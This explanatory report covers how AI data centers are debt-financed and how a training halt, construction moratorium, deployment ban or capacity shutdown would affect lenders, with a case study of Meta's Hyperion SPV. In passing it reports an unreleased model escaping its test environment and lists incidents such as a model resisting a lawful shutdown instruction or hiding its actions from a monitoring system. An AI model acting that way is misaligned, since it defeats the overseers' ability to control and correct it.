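# Debt-financed AI data centers and the risk that a pause triggers a credit crisis

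## How borrowed money came to pay for AI data centers

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. The largest technology companies used to pay for them mostly out of their own earnings, but in 2025 and 2026 they and the firms that build for them turned to borrowing on a large scale. By October 2026, the debt sold on public markets to fund advanced computing came to more than $1.1 trillion, according to a Federal Reserve estimate reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

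In July 2026, US lawmakers proposed giving the government authority to shut down the most powerful AI models, as Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, noted in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* A pause here means a government-ordered or agreed halt to training new models, building data centers, deploying models, or running existing ones. Lenders expect to be repaid from AI revenue or from rent that AI companies pay, so a pause could leave some loans unpaid. The claim that AI has become "too big to pause" is that the expected financial damage would stop authorities from ordering a pause they otherwise thought was right.

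Five very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, account for most of the spending: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models and rent much of their computing capacity. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave borrow to buy AI chips and rent out access to them. Developers put up buildings and lease them to any of these companies.

### The basic terms, in one example

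The Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a campus drawing 200 megawatts, about the electricity use of 170,000 average US households, costs roughly $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for about $5.6 billion of that, the building for $2.2 billion and extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. The following example, in which a hyperscaler wants such a campus, uses these cost estimates and invented financing terms.

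The hyperscaler might pay for the computing equipment by issuing bonds. A bond is a tradable promise to repay a fixed sum on a fixed date, with interest paid until then. Large companies' bonds are often unsecured, so bondholders have no claim on particular chips and depend on the whole company's income for repayment.

The hyperscaler may prefer to rent the building and its power supply, which together cost $2.6 billion. In that case, a developer sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company created to own one asset and owe the debt raised against it. The developer's investors put in $400 million of their own money, and the SPV borrows the other $2.2 billion. It can borrow from a bank or use private credit, which means loans that investment funds and insurers make outside public bond markets. The hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease at $300 million a year, and the SPV pays its lenders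 out of that rent.

If the rent stops, the lenders' options depend on the loan's terms. Under a non-recourse loan, they can seize the building but cannot pursue the developer for any shortfall, as they could under a recourse loan. Senior lenders are repaid before junior ones. If the SPV owes $1.8 billion in senior debt and $400 million in junior debt, and the building sells for $2 billion after a default, the senior lenders recover everything, the junior lenders recover half, and the developer's investors lose their whole stake.

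Refinancing means repaying a maturing loan with a new one. If the SPV's loan falls due after five years, the rent will have paid off only part of it, and the SPV must borrow the rest from new lenders on whatever terms they then offer. Property companies do this routinely, but a borrower that has never missed a payment can still fail when its loan matures. Loans to AI companies tend to mature soon. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, found that private credit loans to these companies ran for 4.7 years on average.

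### From cash to borrowing

The five hyperscalers increased their capital spending, the money they put into long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026. Capital spending would then for the first time exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before such investment.

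Some companies' capital spending already exceeds the cash their operations generate. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion and the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a shortfall of about $35 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was negative $9.1 billion. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports these figures from company accounts.

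A company in that position can spend its savings, sell new shares or borrow. Aldasoro and colleagues note that AI share prices are volatile, that companies can sell stock on good terms only for short periods, and that each sale dilutes the existing owners. Debt lets a company spread the cost over the years in which the asset earns money. This advantage applies more to the building than to the computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of a campus's cost. According to Hepp, faster chips displace the old ones every two or three years.

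Hyperscalers' bond borrowing rose abruptly in 2025. They issued about $28 billion of corporate bonds a year on average between 2020 and 2024, then about $120 billion in 2025, and passed the 2025 amount within the first half of 2026, according to Hepp's figures in Chicago Booth. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports estimates of $228 billion to $296 billion for the whole of 2026. Advanced computing made up less than 6% of new investment-grade bonds from US companies outside finance in 2023 and about 31% in 2026, by the Federal Reserve's count. Investment-grade borrowers are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. In the week from October 29 to November 5, 2026, four companies raised $50 billion and another 15 billion euros.

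Companies also borrowed outside the bond market. Some projects carry risks that banks and bond buyers traditionally avoid, such as unfinished construction, uncertain power supply or dependence on one tenant. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that private credit suits these projects better because lender and borrower negotiate each deal directly. Renting from an SPV also appeals to hyperscalers because it replaces a large upfront payment with years of rent and keeps most of the SPV's debt off their balance sheets. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations resemble debt in economic terms. Meta's Hyperion project, which Van Nieuwerburgh examines in detail, follows this pattern.

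Lenders who would hesitate to lend to a new company with one building will do so if a hyperscaler has promised 15 years of rent. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, AI labs also gain access to infrastructure through the balance sheets and creditworthiness of the hyperscalers that supply them.

Hepp says the hyperscalers are not in trouble, and the companies in the BIS data had historically carried much less debt than other US firms. A hyperscaler whose spending exceeds its cash flow can also close the gap by building less, but an SPV can't, because its debt is already outstanding and the rent is its only income.

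Future borrowing depends on how much gets built. Van Nieuwerburgh projects about $10.3 trillion of US investment over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year, which would be larger relative to the economy than the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS judged the boom unremarkable by historical standards because, at around 1% of US GDP, it was about the size of the shale boom of the mid-2010s and half as large as the rise in technology investment during the 1990s. They looked at spending up to mid-2025, while Van Nieuwerburgh adds up a pipeline of projects that runs to 2032. Most of his $10.3 trillion has not yet been spent or borrowed, so it should not be counted in estimates of what existing lenders could lose.

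### How much debt there is

No official register of AI debt exists. The most useful breakdown is Hepp's mid-2026 inventory, which he compiled for a working paper and summarized for Chicago Booth.

| Type of financing | Approximate amount | Main source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' senior unsecured bonds | $520 billion | Income of the whole company |
| Project and data-center finance | $250 billion | Rent from the tenants of particular facilities |
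| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Income from the specific assets behind each security |
| Private credit | $200 billion (estimate) | Varies by deal |
| Neocloud borrowing secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion | Customers' payments for computing, then sale of the chips |

These debts add up to about $1.07 trillion. The hyperscalers owe nearly half directly, and they have large incomes from advertising, retail and software that a halt to AI training would not affect. The remaining debt, roughly $545 billion, depends more heavily on narrow sources of income, such as one tenant's rent or the demand for one stock of chips. A pause would threaten that debt first, so the full total is a poor measure of the money at risk.

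The total is approximate. A loan secured on chips can also be a private credit loan, so it could be counted twice if the loans are sorted incorrectly. Hepp leaves out financing by chip makers and the guarantees they give their customers, because nobody can measure these reliably. He describes the private credit figure as his own estimate.

BIS research by Aldasoro and colleagues also puts outstanding private credit to AI firms at a little over $200 billion, but the agreement is weak support for either figure because the BIS figure isn't limited to data centers. Aldasoro and colleagues counted loans to companies that the data provider PitchBook files under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" and "Cloud Tech", which include software firms that will never own a data center. The average loan in their data was $169 million, around 2% of the cost of one 200-megawatt campus. Deals have also grown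 since. In June 2026 a single SPV, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, raised $35 billion to buy chips for Anthropic's use. Private credit is the entry in the inventory most likely to be too low.

The Federal Reserve's newer figure, more than $1.1 trillion outstanding in October 2026, is almost identical to Hepp's total but measures something different. It counts "public debt", meaning debt sold on public markets (not debt that governments owe), and the Fed says that private credit deals make the full amount harder to measure. Hepp's total includes private credit and stops at mid-year. Adding his $200 billion of private credit to the Fed's figure gives about $1.3 trillion. This is a rough guess because Hepp and the Fed define AI debt differently, but it is probably closer to the full amount than either figure alone.

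The Fed also reported that debt issuance for advanced computing had passed $680 billion for 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Issuance measures new borrowing over a period, some of which may replace older debt. The $1.1 trillion is the amount still owed on a given date. It already includes whatever part of the $680 billion remains unpaid, so adding the two figures would count that debt twice.

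Estimates of new borrowing also depend on which debt they count. Another market estimate of AI-related issuance in 2026 is $599 billion. The Fed's measure includes publicly offered debt and Rule 144A securities, which large institutions can buy and trade among themselves, according to EconoTimes. It excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a borrower sells privately to chosen investors. Some SPV debt is privately placed, so the Fed's figure can miss part of the borrowing tied to data-center leases.

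According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed also put the combined on-balance-sheet debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom at more than $800 billion by the middle of 2026. However, Fed Governor Michael Barr, quoted by Lichtenberg, said in November that he expected the total to pass that mark before the end of the year. Either way, the figure leaves out developers, neoclouds and SPVs, where the weaker borrowers are.

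### Signed leases that balance sheets do not yet show

Hyperscalers have also promised to rent many buildings that are not ready yet. A tenant generally records a lease as a liability on its balance sheet when the landlord makes the building available. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts.

Moody's counted $969 billion of future data-center lease commitments at the top five US hyperscalers at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). S&P Global Ratings put signed leases that had not begun at about $675 billion. Hepp cites that figure but leaves it out of his inventory. The Fed's count for its seven companies had passed $1 trillion by mid-2026. It is higher than Moody's total partly because it includes two more companies and partly because it is more recent, but the published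 totals do not show how much of the difference is due to each.

Hepp has good reason to leave the leases out. Funded debt is money that a borrower has already received and must repay. A tenant whose lease has not begun has received neither money nor a building. The lease totals are also undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. In the example above, 15 years of rent at $300 million comes to $4.5 billion undiscounted. At an interest rate of 6%, those payments are worth about $2.9 billion today, not far from the $2.6 billion cost of the building and its power supply. Treating the lease as equivalent to a $4.5 billion bond would overstate it by more than half.

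Adding leases to debt also counts some money twice. Developers use signed leases to raise construction loans, so a loan may be outstanding well before the lease begins. The SPV in the example owes $2.2 billion and will repay it from the hyperscaler's rent. An analyst who adds the rent to the loan counts the same money as both the tenant's commitment and the landlord's debt.

This link is also why the leases matter in a pause. If a construction halt prevented a building from being finished, the lease might never begin, but the developer would still owe the money that the lease had helped it borrow. The problem would not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

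Besides the leases, the Fed found more than $2 trillion of other commitments at the same seven companies, mainly in two forms. Take-or-pay contracts oblige a customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Residual value guarantees oblige the guarantor to cover the shortfall if an asset sells for less than an agreed sum. A tenant may guarantee the value of a building it might later leave, and a chip maker may guarantee the value of chips that serve as collateral for a customer's debt. Barr said the leases and these commitments together had a "potential maximum nominal value" above $3 trillion. The actual payments could be lower, because a guarantor pays only if there is a shortfall, and then only the amount of the shortfall. The Bank of England's estimate for the hyperscalers, just over $4 trillion, is higher partly because it includes their debt as well as their off-balance-sheet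 contracts. The range of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion remains the better guide to how much lenders have advanced, which neither of these figures measures.

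## Four kinds of pause and the payments each would stop

The effect of a pause on lenders would depend on which activity the government ordered companies to stop. There are four main possibilities.

A training halt bars companies from training new models with more than a set amount of computing power but lets them keep offering existing models to customers. A construction moratorium stops the building of new data centers, usually above a certain size, and lets existing ones run. A deployment ban bars companies from offering certain models to customers but lets them train others. A capacity shutdown requires companies to switch off their chips, whatever the chips are running. An order to shut down one model counts as a deployment ban here, because the owner can run a different model on the same chips and keep earning.

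The terms of a pause matter as much as its kind. A borrower with a few months of cash can survive a three-week halt but perhaps not a three-year one. Some proposed halts would last until companies met a safety condition, so lenders could not work out when payments would resume. Advance notice gives companies time to finish a building, move customers to another model or raise cash. A moratorium that covers only one US state may move construction to another state rather than stop it. A company that pauses voluntarily can restart when money runs short, which a binding order would prevent.

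### Which payments stop

The table shows how each kind of pause would directly affect four flows of money. Construction draws are the instalments of a construction loan, which the lender pays out as the work advances.

| Kind of pause | Customers' payments to AI labs | Labs' spending on research computing | Construction draws | New chip orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Continue | Stops above the threshold, can continue below it | Continue for projects under way | Fall, because labs need fewer chips for research |
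| Construction moratorium | Continue | Continues | Stop for the blocked projects | Fall, except for chips that go into existing buildings |
| Deployment ban | Stop for the banned models | Can continue while the lab has cash | Continue at first | Fall if the ban lasts |
| Capacity shutdown | Stop wherever the chips are off | Stops wherever the chips are off | Can continue, but the finished building may have no use | Stop |

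Existing lenders depend mainly on the first two flows. Customers' payments fund the labs, and the labs' spending on research computing is income for the cloud companies and landlords that supply them. Construction draws and chip orders go toward new capacity, much of it financed with new debt. If they stop, builders and chip makers lose sales, but the industry also borrows less. Half-finished buildings are the exception, because their owners have already borrowed and need the rest of the loan to finish construction and start collecting rent.

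The table covers only what an order would directly stop. A lab that could no longer train models might still owe money for the computing it had booked, unless its contract excused it.

### How much computing a training halt would touch

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public, gives the latest published split of an AI lab's computing costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.286 billion of revenue and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the computing spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

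Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion. Research cost more than $4.5 billion, or about $6 billion or more if the two uses account for all the spending. Research also took the larger share in an earlier period, when Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing for customers, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than in the first two quarters combined, according to *The finances of AI*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI.

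A training halt might affect only a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs, the long runs that produce a model for release, accounted for a small share of research computing costs at all three. Frontier companies also spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. A halt with a high threshold would stop the final runs but leave most experiments legal, while one with a low threshold could stop much of the experimental work too. If Anthropic's research budget resembles OpenAI's, a training halt could affect from a small fraction to well over half of its computing bill.

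Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If all five divided their computing as Anthropic did in 2026, halting all their research at the end of 2025 would have freed roughly a third of world capacity or less. This estimate is crude because labs divide their computing differently. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of world capacity to keep growing.

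Some of the freed chips would be put to other uses. A lab could serve more customers with them, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The extra capacity would still tend to push down the price of computing. That would do more harm to a neocloud whose contracts were about to expire than to a landlord with 15 years of fixed rent.

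A training halt could improve a lab's finances in the short run by removing a large cost while leaving revenue in place. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than five times what it spent on computing to serve customers. But it would save the research money only if it could stop paying for the capacity. According to Downing, it has contracts for about $800 billion of chips and computing, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Under a long halt, the risk to its landlords and lenders would grow, because the lab would keep paying for research capacity while its models aged and any competitors outside the halt improved.

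### Court cases that seek a training halt

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Such an order would combine a training halt with a ban on new releases, but the companies could keep earning money from models already on sale.

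The order would bind only the defendants. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not among them, so they could keep training models and might take over some of the computing capacity the defendants no longer needed. Lenders can also follow the case through the court, which gives them more warning than an emergency order would.

Other plaintiffs want narrower halts, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight states sued OpenAI for financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. OpenAI could meet Florida's condition by accepting an outside reviewer,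 but the eight states' condition might keep a halt in force for years because there is no agreed test for alignment.

OpenAI has also paused training voluntarily. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in August, reports that the company stopped frontier training and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In late September, after Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) dates that pause to the previous week. A lab that moves chips from training to safety research still uses and pays for them, so this kind of pause has little effect on its suppliers' income.

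### Construction moratoriums and the value of existing data centers

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new AI data centers across the United States until national safeguards were in place. A New York bill from February 2026 would stop permits for new data centers for at least three years, but developers could still build in other states.

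A moratorium would cut chip makers' sales more than builders', because most of the blocked spending would have gone to computing equipment. Data centers cost about $41 billion a gigawatt, so blocking 10 of the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects US developers to complete by 2032 would hold back about $410 billion. Roughly $280 billion of that would have bought chips and other computing equipment.

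The effect on existing debt depends on whether the moratorium covers projects already under construction. Suppose the SPV in the earlier example has arranged to borrow $2.2 billion for its building and has drawn $1.2 billion when the moratorium begins. If construction has to stop, the lenders can withhold the remaining $1 billion, but the SPV still owes interest on what it has drawn. At 6%, that is $72 million a year, and the unfinished building earns no rent. If the moratorium applies only to projects that have not broken ground, the SPV can finish its building and start collecting rent.

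Owners of finished data centers might gain from a moratorium. Normally a landlord cannot charge much more than the rent on a comparable new building, because tenants could commission one instead, but a moratorium would remove that option. Suppose the finished building in the example, which cost $2.6 billion, earns $300 million a year, and its lease comes up for renewal during a moratorium. If a shortage of space lets the owner charge $400 million a year, a buyer who wants the same percentage return would pay about $3.5 billion for the building. The lenders would gain too, because their collateral would be worth more relative to the loan.

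This scarcity effect has limits. A landlord with 12 years left on a fixed lease cannot raise the rent, so the tenant gets the benefit of holding space that others want. Many older data centers also cannot replace blocked AI campuses. Conventional racks often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while racks of AI chips can draw well over 100 and increasingly need liquid cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many existing facilities would need extensive retrofits. The gain would go mainly to owners of modern buildings with secure power and to owners whose leases expire soon.

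How much a construction moratorium would benefit existing data center owners depends partly on demand for computing. Given the shortage Epoch AI described in June, a moratorium would help them by raising rents. A training halt at the same time would push rents down, because labs would need less computing for research. Owners would also gain less if investors saw the moratorium as a first step toward restrictions on AI services.

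A capacity shutdown has the reverse effect on the data centers it covers, because it removes their income. If the tenant in the example stopped paying during a six-month shutdown, the SPV would lose $150 million in rent while still owing about $11 million a month in interest on its $2.2 billion loan. The owner of the computing equipment would lose value even if the chips were undamaged. If $5.6 billion of equipment has to earn back its cost over five years, each idle month loses about $93 million of its value. An idle building loses value much more slowly than idle chips do. If the shutdown covered only some companies or countries, capacity elsewhere would become scarcer and more valuable.

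### Deployment bans and the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government shut down powerful models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Chicago Booth's Stefan Hepp counts the proposal among the events that could weaken projected demand for paid AI capacity. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

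The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

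The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and offer it to others. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The bill doesn't seem to cover a neocloud that only rents out chips, though the neocloud could lose income if the bill covered its main customer.

An order would come with almost no notice. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, and an appeal would not suspend the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. It would also have 60 days from the date of the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill does not limit how long an order could last.

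A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A large lab could lose much more than that by obeying, since Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. The fine alone might not make a company comply, but the government could also go to court.

Despite the bill's name, an order under it would probably leave data centers running. The emergency powers apply to particular AI systems, and the list of actions does not mention training or construction. The bill also calls for officials writing the rules to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. A company that could switch customers to an older model might keep part of its revenue. The bill makes no provision for the company's lenders or landlords.

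Earlier export controls had already halted deployment of two models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Because the halt lasted less than three weeks, it is only weak evidence of how a long ban would affect a lab's ability to pay its suppliers.

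A longer ban would hurt the lab more than it would hurt the owners of the chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Customers who lost access to one lab's model could switch to a rival's or rent chips to run an open one. Some of the demand for computing would remain, but it might move to different data centers. A building leased for the banned lab could lose its income while a neocloud elsewhere gained customers.

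### A proposed international agreement

If a country restricts AI work, the work can move abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this by proposing a binding agreement led by the United States and China. Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The agreement would cap the computing used to train any model and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. It would last until developers could proceed without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. People could keep using current AI applications.

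The cap is 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of its top speed, would need about 700,000 hours to perform that many. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the training run would cost less than $2 million, far below the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. A cap this low would rule out many of the labs' experiments as well as their final runs, and the research ban would rule out more. For a lab like Anthropic, the agreement could therefore end most of the research that accounts for over half of its computing bill, without cutting off the revenue from its existing models.

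The agreement would also require owners to keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. A large debt-financed data center could keep serving customers under this rule if it accepted inspection. If an owner refused inspection, or if inspectors could not monitor the site, the owner would have to move the chips or stop using them, and the agreement would amount to a capacity shutdown for that owner.

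## Special-purpose vehicles and lease chains

A halt to some AI activity could leave a loan unpaid, depending on the contracts between the company that uses a data center and the investors who paid for it. Meta and Oracle both rent campuses from special-purpose vehicles, whose lenders expect to be repaid from that rent. Meta will use its Louisiana campus itself and can pay the rent from its advertising income. Oracle resells computing from its campuses, mainly to OpenAI. Oracle's arrangement is a lease chain, a series of contracts in which each party uses payments from the party below it to pay the party above it.

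### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta started building the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024 as its sole owner. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture, in which it holds 20% and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80%. Meta said in 2025 that the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections would cost about $27 billion, excluding the chips.

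An SPV called Beignet raised $27.3 billion for the project by selling bonds that pay 6.58% interest and mature in 2049. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below its rating for Meta. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt. Meta pays the extra interest through its rent. In return, the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, which protects its credit rating and encourages investors to keep valuing it like a software company.

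Beignet is legally separate from Meta, so its bondholders have no general claim on Meta if Beignet runs short of money. They rely on Meta's promises to pay rent and to make up a shortfall in the campus's value if it leaves. The guarantee of the campus's value set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

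### The right to leave and its price

Data-center tenants used to sign first leases of 10 to 15 years. Hyperscalers now want shorter ones because chips age quickly and AI's future profits are uncertain, as IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) explains. Hyperion's lenders wanted 20 years of income, so the compromise was five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. Meta can leave when any of them ends, and it can also give up only part of the campus.

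If Meta leaves, the venture puts the property up for sale, and Meta's residual value guarantee covers any shortfall below an agreed minimum. Van Nieuwerburgh's lecture *Data Centers* (2026) gives the payment as a formula:

Meta's payment = max(0, guaranteed minimum − sale value)

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. The guaranteed minimum for the whole campus is about $28 billion, according to Meta's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, and declines over time. Van Nieuwerburgh says the guaranteed amounts are enough to repay the bondholders.

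Rent for the first four years comes to $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta puts its maximum loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, which combines its ownership stake, the first leases, its remaining share of the construction costs and the full guaranteed minimum. Meta could lose that much only if it paid all the rent and the campus then proved worthless.

### Why Meta's balance sheet omits these promises

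The first leases will appear on Meta's balance sheet when they begin in 2029. Under US accounting rules, a tenant includes later renewals only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew. A company records such a guarantee only if it will probably have to pay, and Meta judges that it will not. Meta also leaves out the venture's own debt, saying it does not control the decisions that most affect the venture's results, mainly about finding new tenants or buyers.

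Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta must either renew its lease or leave, so one of the two obligations will arise even though Meta records neither. This slightly overstates the problem, because leaving would cost Meta nothing if the campus sold for more than the guaranteed minimum. S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above that minimum.

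David Gonzales, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, told IFR that the accounting does not match the expected economics of the deal. Moody's may add such obligations to its own measure of a company's debt. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but said it had been "especially challenging" to judge whether the venture belonged on Meta's balance sheet.

S&P's position depends on the campus keeping its value. A long pause in training could lower that value and also reduce Meta's need for the campus, so the guarantee would be most likely to cost money when Meta had the most reason to leave.

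### How much Hyperion could lose

Beignet owes $27.3 billion against about $30.4 billion of assets. The owners' equity is the remaining $3.1 billion, so a fall of just over 10% in asset value would wipe it out. Beignet's debt is about 90% of the value of its assets, while Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt on data centers and their power infrastructure is often 70% to 80%. The appraisal that S&P cites would imply more equity, at least while demand for AI campuses stays strong.

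The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. In *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (2026), Karl Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, gives a ratio of 1.12 for Hyperion and calls the margin "wafer-thin". He attributes the figure to the later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper that Brookings published. At 1.12, a fall of about 11% in cash flow would leave Beignet unable to cover its payments in full.

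The published rent allows a rough check. If Beignet repaid its debt in equal annual payments over the 20 years of leases, each payment would be about $2.5 billion. The $3.1 billion rent would cover that about 1.2 times. Running costs or a different repayment schedule could explain the gap. On either figure, Beignet could not pay its lenders if it lost a fifth of its income.

These cushions matter less while Meta is the tenant, because its rent does not fall when the market does. They would matter more if Meta stopped paying, or if it left and the next tenant paid less.

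### A pause before the rent begins

If a construction moratorium stopped work on Hyperion in 2027 for three years, Beignet's lenders could not limit their losses by withholding later instalments, because Beignet borrowed the full $27.3 billion at the start. Beignet owes about $1.8 billion a year in interest, which it has to pay from money it has already raised or from its owners' contributions until rent begins in 2029.

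According to *Study: META & Blue Owl JV*, a summary of the deal by the investment blogger findvalue23, Meta would owe full rent from June 1, 2029, even if the campus was unfinished, though it would receive credits that it could recover gradually. Meta also covers construction costs above 105% of the budget, so the venture pays the first 5% over budget, or roughly $1.4 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh likewise says Meta bears the risk of delays and cost overruns.

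If the moratorium gave Meta no legal excuse to stop paying, Meta would pay about $3.1 billion a year for a campus it could not use, and the lenders would receive their money on time.

A permanent construction ban would be more dangerous for the lenders. Meta could decline to renew in 2033, and the unfinished campus might sell for very little. Most of the $28 billion could then depend on whether the guarantee applied to a campus that had never opened. Meta and the bondholders might disagree about that, because the guarantee covers the first 16 years "of operations".

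A training halt before 2029 would have little immediate effect on the lenders. Construction could continue, and Meta would still owe rent from the same date. It could use the campus to run existing models.

### A pause at a renewal date

Suppose Hyperion opens on schedule, but a training halt is in force when the first leases end in 2033 and Meta no longer needs the campus. In this invented example, the guaranteed minimum has fallen to $25 billion, Beignet still owes $24 billion, and the halt has cut the campus's sale value to $15 billion.

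If Meta leaves, it pays $10 billion under the guarantee. This payment and the sale price total $25 billion, enough to repay the lenders. If Meta stays and the rent is unchanged, it pays about $12.3 billion over the next four years and faces the same decision in 2037.

Leaving costs Meta more as the campus's sale value falls. If the campus were worth only $11 billion, Meta would owe $14 billion under the guarantee, more than it would pay in rent over another four years. A severe halt could therefore lead Meta to keep a campus it did not need. Meta would bear the cost either way, and the lenders would lose money only if Meta failed to pay or if the guarantee's conditions limited its payment.

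A construction moratorium at the renewal date could instead raise the sale value by making modern data centers scarce. If the value rose above $25 billion, Meta could leave without paying anything.

The start date of a halt also matters. If the halt began soon after a lease renewal and ended within four years, Meta would have no chance to leave during it.

### Whether Meta could keep its promises

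In the first quarter of 2026, Meta earned $26.8 billion in profit on revenue of $56.3 billion. Advertising supplied 98% of that revenue. The $10 billion guarantee payment in the example would take less than half of that quarter's profit.

Besides Hyperion, Meta had signed about $183 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of March 2026. It also had $238 billion of other commitments it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centers. A long halt could leave it paying for a great deal of unwanted capacity at once.

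Of the four kinds of pause, only a capacity shutdown is likely to interrupt Meta's advertising income, and only if the order covers the data centers that run Facebook and Instagram. Beignet's creditors have no comparable second source of income, so their position depends on Meta's. Schmedders reports that S&P has changed its outlook to negative for both Meta and Beignet's debt.

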